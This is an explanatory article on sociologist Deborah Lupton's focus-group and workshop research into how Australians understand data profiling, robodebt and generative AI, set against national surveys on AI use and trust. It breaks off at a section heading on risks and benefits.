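# Deborah Lupton's research on how Australians make sense of AI and automated decision-making

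## Who is Deborah Lupton, and how does she study what people make of AI?

Deborah Lupton is a sociologist at UNSW Sydney who studies how people understand, use and feel about digital technology and the data it collects on them. Since the mid-2010s she has asked Australians about data tracking, then about software that makes decisions about people, and most recently about AI tools such as ChatGPT. She and her co-authors bring together a few dozen people, in person or online, give them questions or creative tasks, and read their responses closely.

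Much of her earlier research concerned health, medicine and risk. According to UNSW Sydney's *Professor Deborah Lupton*, she works across two of the university's centres, one for social research in health and one for social policy, and leads a research group called the Vitalities Lab. Her work on AI also sits inside a much larger enterprise, the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, or ADM+S. When the federal government announced the centre in October 2019, UNSW Sydney (2019) put its funding at $71.1 million. The government was to give $31.8 million of that over seven years. Universities and partner organisations, among them Google Australia, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the Australian Red Cross and Volvo, were to supply the other $39.3 million in money and in-kind support. (Lupton's participants routinely name Google when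 they talk about being tracked, so the partnership is worth knowing about.)

ADM+S opened in 2020 and has groups at eight universities. Lupton leads the UNSW group, heads the centre's work on health and co-leads its People program. According to ADM+S, the program's researchers examine how people make, operate and reinvent automated systems. Lupton is one of 18 chief investigators, so much of the centre's research is not hers.

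### The vocabulary

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. A mild example is a social media platform choosing which news stories appear in someone's feed. The example most Australians would think of is robo-debt, a scheme in which Centrelink, the federal welfare agency, used software to check benefit recipients' income and tax data and then pursued them for supposed overpayments. Lupton (2020) recounts in *Thinking With Care About Personal Data Profiling* that critics called the processing inaccurate and the treatment unfair, and that the news media took up the story in late 2016 and early 2017.

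Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. Notley and Chambers define it similarly in *Most Australians are worried about artificial intelligence, new survey shows*. A tenant who asks ChatGPT to draft a complaint to the landlord has chosen to use generative AI, but people mostly don't choose automated decision-making (ADM), and often don't know that it has been used on them.

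Lupton's other terms concern data, and a train trip can illustrate them. When a Sydney commuter taps an Opal card, the city's public transport smartcard, the trip becomes a digital record. This is an example of datafication, which means turning people's activities, bodies and relationships into digital information. Using the records to watch where the commuter goes is dataveillance. The watcher might be a government agency, a company or a suspicious spouse, and Lupton also counts people who watch themselves, for instance by tracking their own sleep. Data profiling combines the trips with other traces, such as pharmacy purchases and music streaming, to describe the commuter or predict their behaviour. Targeted advertising is the form of profiling that most people notice.

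### What she looks for in a transcript

Two ideas from social theory shape how Lupton reads what participants say. One is the social imaginary, a shared stock of ideas and stories through which people picture how something works and where it is heading. Hardly anyone in a focus group has seen inside Facebook's advertising system, so participants put together a picture from films, news reports, friends' anecdotes and their own experience of odd advertisements. A researcher studying imaginaries therefore looks for borrowed characters and plots, who wins and who gets hurt in them, and the future a speaker takes for granted. In the Sydney focus groups that Lupton and Michael (2017) describe in *‘Depends on Who’s Got the Data’*, one man referred to data collection as "this whole Big Brother thing". The phrase suggests a single powerful watcher looking down on everyone, an image that fits less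 well if the watcher is a colleague or a parent.

The other idea is more-than-human theory, the view that people and things, including technologies and data, shape each other and share the power to act. For example, when someone walks around the block at ten at night because their watch shows 9,400 steps, the person, the watch and the number together produce the walk. In Lupton's version, as Carrigan (2019) summarises it in *How do data come to matter?*, people may change their behaviour in response to data they can make sense of. Data that nobody finds useful go dormant, but someone may revive them later.

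In her 2020 article, Lupton said she used this theory to look for "affective forces, relational connections, and agential capacities" as she read, that is, what people feel, whom and what they are tied to, and what they and a technology can do together. One woman in the Sydney groups remarked that if you want an app "you have to let them use all your data", then added that the app could be really useful. Lupton and Michael did not analyse the remark under these headings, but it shows how they would work. The woman sounds resigned, her phone connects her to an unnamed "them", and she becomes able to do something by giving something up. Classifying the remark simply as "privacy concerns" would probably miss her point that the app could be useful.

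The headings are broad enough to fit almost any comment about a gadget. Researchers use them to decide what to pay attention to, and no transcript could prove them wrong.

Lupton does not set out to test whether her participants' beliefs are accurate. She said so explicitly in 2020, reasoning that any perspective is situated and shaped by culture and life history. If a participant believes that a phone listens in on conversations, Lupton would want to know where the idea came from and what the person does about it. There is a good case for this approach, since people delete apps and refuse services because of what they believe, true or not. But her work does not measure how well Australians understand AI. The approach is also hard to apply consistently. Lupton and Michael traced their participants' suspicion partly to a lack of knowledge about what happens to personal data, a judgement that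 requires some standard of what there is to know.

### The Sydney focus groups

Lupton's later research keeps the basic approach of her study with fellow sociologist Mike Michael, which was to give people something to work on and see what they say. Michael and Lupton (2016) set out the questions behind that study in *Toward a manifesto for the ‘public understanding of big data’*. They wanted to know how, when and where people come across big data, whom they trust to comment on it, and how the public can scrutinise the systems that use it.

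People asked directly about data privacy tend to give stock answers, so Lupton and Michael borrowed a technique from design called cultural probes. These are playful or provocative objects and tasks that prompt people to think in unfamiliar ways. Designers have usually given people probes to take home, such as disposable cameras, diaries or postcards with questions on the back, but Lupton and Michael turned them into group exercises.

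They held six focus groups in late 2014, each with eight people. The first was a trial run with university students, after which they adjusted the methods slightly and explained more. A market research company recruited the other five groups from its panels of volunteers, and every participant received a gift card. The 48 participants were ethnically mixed and evenly split between men and women. However, 35 of them were aged 35 or younger, nobody was over 55, and only 13 had no university-level education.

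In the Daily Big Data Task, each group drew a timeline of a typical person's day on butcher's paper and marked where someone might be collecting data on that person. The aim was to find out both what people knew and what they didn't. Participants named many examples, including security cameras, loyalty cards, road tolls, gym records, pub Wi-Fi and even smart mattresses. They were much vaguer about who was collecting the data, and usually just said "they". Nobody in any group brought up Edward Snowden, the American contractor who had revealed mass surveillance by security agencies the year before, although one group did talk about the government "spying on everyone". Hackers hardly came up either. But drawing a typical day encourages people to talk about places like shops and trains, so they may well have known more than they mentioned.

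The Digital Profile Card Game worked in the opposite direction, from a finished profile back to its sources. Participants drew cards giving a made-up person's demographic details, job, cultural tastes and health, and filled in blank cards with details of their own. They then discussed how someone could have gathered these details digitally and how they might be used. One group's cards described a single 63-year-old woman, a full-time student with a chronic illness who didn't drive and liked the band Queen. The group worked out that pharmacy records, Spotify and a transport card could have revealed most of this. They also worried that burglars might learn when she was in hospital, and that advertisers might push dubious alternative treatments at her.

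The article takes its title from a man whose group had drawn a person with severe depression in the card game. He said friends who knew about it could ring up and ask how the person was going, but an employer who found out might discriminate, so the same fact could help or harm depending on who held it. His point was more exact than anything the timelines produced. Lupton and Michael credited the card game with bringing out the friendlier, more consensual kinds of watching that participants had barely mentioned before.

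For the Personal Data Machine, pairs invented one device to collect data on themselves and another to collect data on other people. Most of the devices for themselves concerned health and household order, such as a sweat analyser that checked the wearer's diet, a heart monitor disguised as a pendant, and a kitchen that gave nutritional advice. The devices for other people were more startling, and included a lie detector, a machine for finding out workmates' salaries, a monitor for tracking the social life of a possibly unfaithful partner, and a microchip to locate a child at all times. One pair designed an app to record dreams, then linked it to a dating service so that prospective couples could compare dreams.

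Lupton and Michael saw in these inventions a willingness to take part in ever more intrusive surveillance, strong enough to override what the same people had said about Big Brother. A short design exercise is limited evidence for that conclusion. The instructions asked for a data-gathering machine, a slideshow of speculative gadgets set the tone, and the researchers encouraged pairs to be as surreal as they liked. Sketching a microchip for a child shows that a pair can imagine wanting one, but not that they would use it. The setup less easily explains why most of the devices had the inventor watching from above, sometimes covertly, for the inventor's own benefit, since the instructions had not required that.

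Across the tasks, participants alternated between valuing what their data did for them and distrusting what others might do with it. Several called the extent of the collection "scary" but struggled to say what it meant for their own lives. Some of them did not object to collection itself. The man who talked about Big Brother didn't care what anyone collected on him, so long as only people who needed the information used it, for his benefit or the community's. *Big Data Seductions and Ambivalences* (Lupton and Michael, 2015), an earlier account of the same groups, reports that he also wanted strict controls on access and thought the existing ones too loose.

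The tasks also changed how participants thought. One woman called the timeline "eye-opening" because she had never thought about how many people were collecting data on her. This is useful for public education, but it complicates the research because the session partly shaped what she said afterwards. The transcripts record what people think after being prompted to consider the subject.

### What a small sample can and cannot show

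Another man in the Sydney groups reasoned that Facebook must be passing on information about what he did on the site, because other companies then contacted him. A questionnaire could have recorded that he was worried about data sharing, but it would have missed this reasoning, which someone who wants to explain data sharing to the public needs to know about. Small qualitative studies are good at bringing out the range of views people hold and the reasoning behind them, including views that a survey designer would not have thought to offer as an option.

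These studies can't show how common a view is among Australians. If half of 48 randomly sampled people said something, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 48), or about 14 percentage points either way. Lupton and Michael's participants were volunteers rather than a random sample, and they were younger and better educated than Australians overall. They also sat in groups where each could hear what the others said, so their answers were not independent. When Lupton writes that "most" participants thought something, she is describing the people in the study. The same applies to the later work, from the Data Personas study and the 2021 workshops to the mid-2025 research on generative AI that Lupton and Bailey-Charteris (2026) reported in *‘You can’t put the cat back in the bag once it’s out’*.

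Two national surveys, neither led by Lupton, have measured how many Australians use generative AI. ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), produced in partnership with Google, reports a survey of more than 3,500 adults, 48.6% of whom had used it at least once. By the same formula, a random sample of that size has a margin of error under two percentage points. Some of Lupton's colleagues at ADM+S ran the other survey. Information Age's *Australia is facing an ‘AI divide’* reports that they also found a figure of almost half, with use uneven across the country.

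Lupton has used both interviews and a survey to study Australians' experiences of COVID-19. She conducted three rounds of 40 interviews between 2020 and 2022, followed by a nationally representative survey of 1,000 people in September 2023. In *It's 4 years since the first COVID case in Australia* (The Conversation, 2024), she described the interview findings as "not generalisable" but rich in insight. She does not appear to have run a similar survey on AI or automated decision-making, so figures on how many Australians share her participants' views have to come from other researchers.

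## What did Australians make of data profiling and automated decisions before ChatGPT?

Lupton had participants in her Data Personas study write alone, whereas people in the Sydney focus groups talked in front of one another. A research company invited its volunteer panels, signed up the first 40 adults who expressed interest, and gave them four days to type their answers on an online platform where they couldn't see anyone else's. Each received a $60 gift card. The 22 women and 18 men came from every Australian state. Of the 40, 28 were under 40 years old and only two were 60 or older.

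Participants began by listing every way they could think of that others collected information about them. Lupton then introduced the "data persona", defined as "a version of you" put together from the information people leave behind when they use phones, computers and wearable devices or move through places with sensors. She asked who could see or use this persona and how it could help or harm the participant, now, in 10 years and in 20 years. She also asked how people could keep their data safe.

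### Convenience, and a self out of reach

Most participants knew a good deal about profiling. They named Facebook, Google, online shops and travel sites, as well as the tax office, the immigration department and the national health service. Paul (a pseudonym) described cookies, location tracking and companies that buy information from other companies, and concluded that only what he did offline was unavailable to collectors.

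People generally liked what profiling did for them. Jo was pleased that Facebook showed her advertisements matching her searches and that recruiters found her on LinkedIn. When asked about the future, people mostly described the same services working better. Michaela expected governments to use data to decide where to build schools and hospitals. Maria imagined logging in to a system where a virtual version of herself would greet her and know what groceries she bought and when her next dental appointment and car service were due.

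Participants' complaints from their own experience were mostly about advertising. Bronwyn said it led her to spend money on things she didn't need. The more serious harms participants described, such as hacking, scams and identity fraud, were nearly all hypothetical, and Lupton observed that people generally spoke of them as things that could happen to somebody else. Jo conceded that not being anonymous did some harm but said she didn't really worry about it, except that "unsavory characters" might learn where her children lived or went to school.

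Participants were calm partly because they thought profilers knew only superficial things about them. Monica said profilers didn't have full access to "the inner workings of the mind", and Michelle said they didn't know how her experiences had shaped her. Participants saw their life stories, secret thoughts and spirituality as part of a "real self" that no amount of tracking could reach. They also pointed out that people change as they get older, while a profile describes them at one moment.

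The wording of the study may have encouraged this answer. A persona is a public face, and "a version of you" implies an original. Lupton chose the phrase partly so that people would not assume a profile contained every detail about them, so it is less surprising that they said it didn't. But the wording doesn't explain what they said was missing, such as spirituality, which nobody had suggested to them.

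A few participants had more abstract worries about profiling. Kate thought it could reduce a person to a consumer, and that people would feel less free to be themselves if a database might keep a wrong remark forever. Mark objected to employers judging applicants by computer. He wrote that weaknesses should be judged by a person who had got to know the applicant, not by "a computer analysing data points", and he feared that automated judgement would leave people feeling inferior and less connected to others.

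Yet when asked about the future, Mark predicted that employers would be able to use data on candidates' interests and personality to pick exactly the right one out of 50. He counted this as a benefit because it would save time, money and effort. Lupton quotes both answers and doesn't comment on the difference. They may be compatible, since Mark wrote approvingly elsewhere that people could discover him online and assess his abilities "to an extent that I can control". Perhaps he minded profiling only when it showed strangers things he didn't want them to see.

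### Resigned, or in control?

In 2019 the American communication researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow published an influential account of what they called digital resignation. They argued that people give up because they want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to, and that companies cultivate this feeling. A person who clicks "accept" may therefore dislike the terms but see no point in refusing.

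Lupton argued that her participants, by contrast, were unworried because they felt largely in control of their data and believed that the most important parts of themselves had not been collected. (A sense of powerlessness did appear in her later research on generative AI.) Her evidence for this sense of control includes the many precautions people listed. Kerry recommended separate passwords, virus protection and Facebook's privacy settings. Donna stayed off Facebook and turned on her phone's GPS only when she was lost. Desmond was on a "mission" to cut back the information about himself so that only a skeleton would remain in 20 years.

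This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Lupton had asked participants how they could protect their data. Someone who feels powerless can still repeat the standard advice about passwords. Some suggestions protect only people who are willing to do without the service, such as Sarah's "never going online" and Steve's plan to go back to a paper notebook. David, one of the most technically knowledgeable participants, warned that nothing could guarantee stored data would survive. To distinguish resignation from control, a researcher would need to ask what people would change about data collection if they could, and whether they ever expected to get it. Neither question was among those Lupton analysed in the article.

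*Sharing Is Caring* (Lupton, 2021) reports telephone interviews about self-tracking from mid-2016 with 40 Australians who regularly recorded some aspect of their lives, usually their health, exercise or diet and sometimes their spending. They were generally reticent about the results, and very few posted them online. They decided whom to tell by considering how close the relationship was, how revealing the information was, and whether it would help the other person. Dan, for example, showed his partner the graphs in his exercise app because he wanted her to take it up too. Participants also shared information with experts they trusted. Greg took weekly averages of his blood pressure and pulse to his doctor every six weeks, and the doctor used them to adjust his medication.

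These decisions were careful, but nearly all concerned people the self-trackers knew. Few had thought much about what software companies, government agencies or hackers might do with the same records, and many assumed that nobody would be interested. Only Matt, who worked in IT, suggested that a health insurer might get his weight data from Fitbit and refuse a claim.

Lupton again concluded that the group felt in control rather than resigned. One interviewee, Sharon, doesn't fit this conclusion well. She said that caring about such things was "long gone", and that anyone who used the internet was "already open to it all". That is very close to what Draper and Turow meant by resignation, although Sharon also thought that companies wanted her only as a statistic and had no interest in her identity. Lupton thought the others were unaware of how far companies could use their data for profiling.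 People can hardly resign themselves to something they haven't considered, so their lack of resignation doesn't tell us much about how they would feel if they knew more.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is a harder test of the idea that Australians were in control of their data. Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave Centrelink only annual income. Centrelink's software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose someone lived on benefits from July to December, then found a job and earned $26,000 by the end of June. The software would assign them an income of $1,000 a fortnight all year, treat the amounts from July to December as undeclared income, and calculate a debt they did not owe.

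Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, group robodebt with Dutch and American systems for clawing back welfare payments, each of which harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people who were already struggling. Tribunal decisions, news coverage, and reports by an ombudsman and a Senate committee failed to stop robodebt. In their account, a class action did. In a settlement the Federal Court approved in 2021, the government agreed to repay more than $751 million and withdraw over $1 billion in debt notices. Because the parties settled, the case created no binding law on automated decisions.

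The Data Personas participants wrote their answers before all this was resolved, since Lupton submitted her article in September 2019. Robodebt had already been prominent in the news, but few participants described any way profiling might make life worse for people already disadvantaged. Lupton had deliberately not reminded them of robodebt or Edward Snowden's revelations, to see whether they would raise such things themselves. She contrasted her study with a British one by Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable, who reminded participants about Snowden before talking to them and found them more concerned and more resigned.

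Not reminding participants of the robodebt scandal avoided prompting them to mention it, but it makes their silence hard to interpret. Lupton took that silence as a sign of "little knowledge or concern about data inequities". However, she asked about "your data persona" and how it could harm "you". A person with a secure job could follow robodebt in the news, be angry about it, and still answer truthfully without mentioning welfare.

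Lupton attributed her participants' attitudes partly to their relative social and economic advantage and to living in Australia, where she thought profiling affected daily life much less than in the United States. In American research, disadvantaged groups had described stigma, exploitation and racism in connection with their data, and she called for studies of such groups in Australia. She reported her own participants' ages, education and ancestry, but not their incomes or whether they had ever claimed benefits. They had less education than one might expect of an advantaged group, as 18 of the 40 had gone no further than high school or technical college. They were also the first to volunteer from a panel of people who answer companies' questions online for a reward, and such people are probably more comfortable than most with handing over information.

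Lupton supported her finding with a national survey from 2016–17 in which only one in 20 respondents reported abuse of their personal information. At that rate, a group of 40 would include about two such people, so it isn't surprising that few of her participants reported such an experience. But the figure covers only misuse that people recognised and described as abuse. Someone who received a robodebt letter might well have believed the debt was real, and so had no misuse to report.

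Robodebt also shows the problem with taking comfort in the "real self". The software needed only an annual income and a record of payments, not anyone's secret thoughts, and it did its damage by getting a simple fact wrong. Strong passwords and a closed Facebook account would not have helped, because the government already had the information. One participant, Alessandra, named the tax office among the organisations whose use of her data saved her time. She saw no harm in any of it, provided that it wasn't intrusive and that "we are able to unsubscribe", but people could not unsubscribe from robodebt.

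Lupton's reading is fairly convincing for advertising, where her participants had years of experience and mistakes did little harm. It is much less convincing for decisions by the state or an employer. Mark came closest to seeing the problem when he objected to strangers judging an applicant from data, but he was thinking about how shallow a profile is, not about what happens when it is wrong.

### Mementos, algorithms and letters

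In *Data Feelings*, Watson and Lupton (2026) describe workshops they held over Zoom in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. Ash Watson is a colleague of Lupton's at UNSW. The 59 participants were aged 14 to 77, and about a third lived outside the big cities. Watson and Lupton ran two workshops for each of four age groups, assuming that people at a similar stage of life would find it easier to talk about their feelings and show one another their creative work.

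Each workshop lasted about an hour. Participants spent a minute writing down what "data" and "personal data" meant to them, discussed their answers, and then had around ten minutes for a creative task, which was different in each workshop. *Data Feelings* covers three of the workshops, which had 21 participants in total, none older than 54.

Six people aged 35 to 54 received the "data mementos" prompt, which asked them for new ways to store digital information or memories they wanted to keep. Rob, a 48-year-old carer, had just told the group that he distrusted TikTok because it was Chinese-owned, and that he expected data to play a key part in future wars. He then proposed a brain implant that would give everyone a near-perfect memory and might help in therapy for trauma. Another participant, Sofia, said she could use one at home to settle arguments about what her husband had promised to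 do.

Rob evidently didn't object to recording more of his life, but he worried about a foreign government holding the record, and he doubted that the Australian government had the technical ability to protect it. A second man in the group, Devesh, designed a memory card that would keep his data off the internet and away from overseas servers, so that he could decide who saw it. This is weak evidence because the prompt had asked for storage devices, but it does suggest that Devesh wanted more control over his data than he had.

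Seven people aged 14 to 20 received the "being an algorithm" prompt. They noted three ways they had generated personal data in the past week, combined the results into a profile of themselves, and considered how accurate it was, who could exploit it and what it left out. Jade, a 19-year-old student and health worker, made a profile that predicted she would want to catch a train, buy some food and scroll through her phone. It could have specified which train and what kind of sushi. She worried about the location data. "It doesn't matter if I eat sushi or pasta," she said, but it did matter who knew where she was, because someone could use that to hurt her physically.

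A 17-year-old in the same group, Charlotte, thought her social media accounts would give an extensive and accurate picture of her, including her home, relatives and interests, and would leave out only her private thoughts. Participants in the earlier Data Personas study had also thought that profilers missed their "real self", but they believed profilers knew only superficial things about them. Charlotte also said that many young people worried about parents constantly checking their location, though she accepted that tracking could be useful for safety if parents did it properly.

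For the third task, Watson and Lupton asked eight people aged 21 to 34 to write a love letter or a break-up letter to their data, adapting a technique that designers use to find out how people feel about a product. Lauren, 29, based hers on the poem in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*, in which a list of complaints turns into a declaration of love. She hated that her data could always find her, and that advertisers used it to play on her insecurities. Then she wrote, "I hate that I don't hate you at all." She added that her data judged her more accurately than she usually judged herself, but perhaps that was because it had seen only the side of her that she had shown it.

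A prompt that offers a choice between love and a break-up is bound to draw out strong, and probably mixed, feelings. Even so, Lauren expresses an ambivalence in her letter that is mostly missing from the typed answers in the Data Personas study. She liked being understood, resented the thing that understood her, and wasn't sure how much it understood. Neither "resigned" nor "in control" describes her attitude very well.

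Watson and Lupton concluded that people were bothered less by the intrusiveness of dataveillance than by what it might expose, and to whom. Shopping and fitness records seemed fairly harmless to participants, but a record of someone's movements did not. This could depend on context, as when Erin, a lawyer in a remote area, shared her location with chosen people so that they could find her if something went wrong in the bush. These findings agree with how the self-trackers chose their confidants, and with what Lupton and Michael had heard in Sydney. The workshops are less useful for comparing age groups, because *Data Feelings* reports one task for each group. It is therefore unclear whether the teenagers dwelt on location because of their age or because they had just spent ten minutes compiling a record of their own week.

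An earlier article, *Research-Creations for Speculating About Digitized Automation* (Lupton and Watson, 2022), drew on other writing prompts from the same workshops. It is mainly about method. It presents creative writing prompts as a way for sociologists to study the futures of emerging digital technologies, and connects this approach with vital materialism, which is related to more-than-human theory and treats objects and materials as lively forces in their own right.

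Automated decisions by government are largely missing from the discussions in *Data Feelings*. Nobody Watson and Lupton quote mentions robodebt, although the court approved the settlement in the year of the workshops. The government technology that did come up was COVIDSafe, Australia's pandemic contact-tracing app, which the researchers call a notorious and expensive failure. Melissa, a 36-year-old hospitality worker, knew others had worried about how the government would handle the data, but her reason for not downloading the app was that it would drain her phone battery.

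## How do Australians use and judge generative AI?

In mid-2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Lupton and Bronwyn Bailey-Charteris asked Australian adults about generative AI. They describe the research, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026, as exploratory and qualitative. They report that nearly all participants had experimented with the tools, whatever their age, gender, ethnicity or location, and that many had made them part of their daily routines.

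Participants were familiar with generative AI but not enthusiastic about it. They saw it as mundane software that was everywhere and that they could no longer avoid. They described it as a tool or helper that saved time on routine tasks at home and at work. Most knew that it often got things wrong and that they had to check its output, but this didn't seem to trouble them much. They did worry about scams, fake information, the privacy of their data, and people losing the ability to learn or think critically.

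Participants also felt powerless to avoid generative AI, because the big technology companies and some employers and educational institutions were determined to promote it. Participants mostly talked about more serious harms in the abstract, or placed them in a future where nobody had restrained the companies.

This sense of powerlessness is the clearest difference from Lupton's earlier research, in which participants felt largely in control of their data. It is much closer to the digital resignation that Draper and Turow described. But Australians may not have changed their minds, since Lupton had asked the earlier group about profiles of themselves and how to protect them, and this group about a product that companies were pushing on everybody.

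National figures on privacy are consistent with this. In the OAIC's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey* (2026), run for the federal privacy regulator, 20% of adults agreed that they were in control of their data privacy, down from 32% in 2023 and 34% in 2020. Some of the latest drop may come from a change of method. The survey switched from an online research panel in 2023 to a probability-based panel, which recruits people at random, in 2026, according to the regulator's notes on the survey (OAIC, 2026).

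### Using a tool without trusting it

People can reasonably use a tool, doubt it and feel unable to refuse it all at once. For example, a tenant might need 30 minutes to write a complaint to her landlord herself, but only 10 to get a draft from ChatGPT and check it. Even if she expects one draft in five to be so bad that she has to start again by hand, a letter takes her 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 minutes on average, so using ChatGPT saves her nearly half her time.

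The saving depends on her recognising a bad draft, which she can do because she knows what the landlord did. If she asks how much notice the law requires before a landlord enters, she may have no idea whether the answer is right. Unfortunately, this second kind of request is very common. Herrington, Biddle and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in Australia*, the full report of ANU's survey with Google, found that people used generative AI most often to search for facts or information. Talbot Mills Research (2026), in *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation*, found that 59% of AI users turned to it to learn something or ask how to do it, and 29% for health advice. (Minderoo, a philanthropic foundation, published that survey as part of a campaign for clearer rules on AI.)

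People also don't always check AI output when they could. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, report that 57% of Australian employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% had made mistakes because of it. Lupton and Bailey-Charteris's participants said that the output needed checking, but that doesn't mean they always checked it. They may have been calm about errors partly because they hadn't noticed many of them.

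Refusing to use AI is harder than checking its output. The tenant can write her own letters, but she will still see AI summaries in her search results, and her employer may expect as much work from her as from colleagues who use ChatGPT. If she refuses, only she is worse off, and the companies carry on as before. Among the employees Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 41% worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI.

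Talbot Mills's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) describes a related complaint from focus groups in June 2026. Participants were generally comfortable with AI as a work tool but much less so with employers using it to monitor staff. Many argued that someone who agrees to monitoring to keep a job has not chosen freely. As one put it, "There's consent, and then there's, you know, consent." They were talking about surveillance rather than chatbots, but an employee whose manager insists on ChatGPT is in much the same position.

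Use is therefore a poor measure of trust. Among the AI users in the Talbot Mills survey, 52% thought AI was moving too fast. When asked to choose, 54% of them said technology companies were more likely to be pursuing profits at any cost than putting proper guardrails in place. Agreeing to a privacy policy doesn't show that people are content either. In the OAIC survey, 69% of adults said they always or often agreed to policies without reading most or all of them. These people were just as likely as other Australians to say that their concern about privacy had grown, and 82% of them felt they had little or no control over their data, compared with 69% of people who read the policies at least sometimes.

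Herrington and colleagues found that 54.7% of people who had used generative AI viewed it positively, compared with 18.7% of those who hadn't. Trying the tools may win people over, or people who already like the idea may be more likely to try them. Nearly half the users did not have a positive view, so using generative AI does not necessarily mean approving of it.

When Herrington and colleagues asked users to pick an analogy for their dealings with generative AI, 47.1% chose "information resource" and 21.2% chose "personal assistant". Both answers fit the picture of AI as a mundane helper in Lupton and Bailey-Charteris's study. But the 6.9% who chose "friend or confidante" presumably don't see it as mundane software. A few users wrote in their own answers, including "an unpleasant necessity these days" and "enemy", which eight people gave.

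### How many Australians use it?

Almost all of Lupton and Bailey-Charteris's participants had deliberately used generative AI, whereas only about half of a random national sample would be expected to have done so. The two studies differ most on age. Lupton and Bailey-Charteris found that age made little difference, but Herrington and colleagues found that more than 70% of people under 35 used generative AI, compared with 12.3% of those aged 75 and over. Herrington and colleagues also found higher use in the capital cities (53.2%) than elsewhere (39.5%), but no gap between men and women.

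The most likely explanation is that people who agree to discuss generative AI with a researcher have usually tried it. "Experimented with" is also a looser test than the one in the ANU survey, where respondents were told to count only deliberate use and leave out products that happened to have generative AI built in. The ANU results qualify the feeling that generative AI is unavoidable, since 64.5% of people who had never used it expected not to use it over the following year. Given the share of non-users, about a third of all adults had avoided deliberate use and meant to continue avoiding it.

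The national surveys don't fully agree either. Lupton's colleagues at ADM+S surveyed more than 5,500 adults in 2024. In *Australia is facing an ‘AI divide’, new national survey shows*, Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues (2025) stress that they included people who had never been online, whom web surveys miss. The Australian figures from Gillespie and colleagues come from a study of 47 countries that began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

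| Survey | Fieldwork | What counted as use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegarty and colleagues | 2024 | Recent use of a generative AI tool | 45.6% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | From November 2024 | Regular use of AI | About 50% |
| Herrington and colleagues | October 2025 | Any deliberate use of generative AI, ever | 48.6% |
| Talbot Mills | January 2026 | Use of AI tools for work or personal purposes | 58% |

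The questions in the table differ too much for the figures to show slow growth. The ANU asked whether people had ever used generative AI, which should give a higher figure than Talbot Mills's question about current use of "AI tools", yet the ANU figure is about nine points lower. The three months between the surveys can't explain the gap, because Talbot Mills had already found 57% in August 2025, before the ANU survey. "AI tools" covers more than generative AI, and the ANU's instruction to ignore built-in features probably lowered its total further.

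The rise from 45.6% to 48.6% is just as unreliable. About two-thirds of the users in the ANU survey said they had started using generative AI at least a year earlier. If they remembered correctly, only about a third of adults had tried it by late 2024, well below the 45.6% that Hegarty and colleagues found that year. The two groups of researchers must have been counting somewhat different things.

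They agree much better on who uses it. In the 2024 survey, 69.1% of people aged 18 to 34 had recently used generative AI, compared with 15.5% of those aged 65 to 74. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *The AI Divide in Australia* (2025), which draws on the same survey, reports use by 62% of people with a bachelor's degree and 4.2% of those who left school at Year 10. Among people who used the tools, 8.6% used a chatbot for conversation or social connection, rising to 19% in remote areas. A small study is likely to miss these chatbot users, although they may have the most unusual relationship with the technology.

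### Four per cent, or 43?

In March 2026 the privacy regulator's researchers found that 4% of Australians considered AI companies trustworthy. Five months earlier, Herrington and colleagues had found that 43.3% trusted tech companies. Most of this gap comes from how the two teams asked the question.

The OAIC's researchers asked 1,504 adults how trustworthy various organisations were in how they "protect and use your personal information". Its media release, *Australians more concerned about privacy as trust in AI languishes, survey finds* (2026), made the much broader claim that 4% believed "that AI companies are worthy of their trust". A person might distrust OpenAI with her medical history and still expect ChatGPT to give her a decent recipe. ANU asked instead whether people trusted tech companies to develop or manage generative AI responsibly.

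The label also matters, since "technology companies", a separate item on the regulator's list, scored 17%. The regulator also offered a middle answer, neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, which 23% chose for technology companies. The ANU survey had four answers and no middle, so people with no firm view had to lean one way. If half of that 23% had leaned towards trust, the regulator's figure would have been about 28%, and if all of them had, 40%. The rest of the gap may reflect the subject, since people answering a half-hour questionnaire about privacy are already thinking about misuse of data. The samples may also differ, because the ANU's respondents came from a consumer panel, and people who join such panels may be more at ease with technology companies than most.

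The 4% is still meaningful, because only 18% chose the middle answer for AI companies and nearly half of all respondents called them very untrustworthy. Respondents in both surveys also rated the Australian government as much more trustworthy than technology companies.

Other researchers asked about the technology itself and got different answers. Gillespie and colleagues found that 36% of Australians were willing to trust a range of AI applications, although 54% thought AI systems were technically competent and helpful. In the Talbot Mills survey, 60% called AI's answers reliable, as did 83% of users. Most people who said "reliable" chose "mostly reliable" over "highly reliable", so they could still expect frequent mistakes, much as Lupton and Bailey-Charteris's participants did.

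Talbot Mills also gave respondents a list of possible problems with AI, and 81% said they were concerned about unreliable or biased outputs. When asked to name AI's biggest risk in their own words, 6% mentioned inaccurate or unreliable answers. The second question allowed for only one main worry, so it understates how many people care, but together the results fit the attitude in the mid-2025 study. Australians know about the errors and will say they are concerned when asked, but errors aren't the first risk they think of.

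That tolerance probably depends on people being able to step in. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person, such as shopping or negotiating a bill, rather than just answering questions. Laguilles (2026) reports in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* that the research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 adults about them in October 2026. Half would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them first. The most widely accepted task was adding items to a shopping list, at only 25%.

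### Risks, benefits and the undecided

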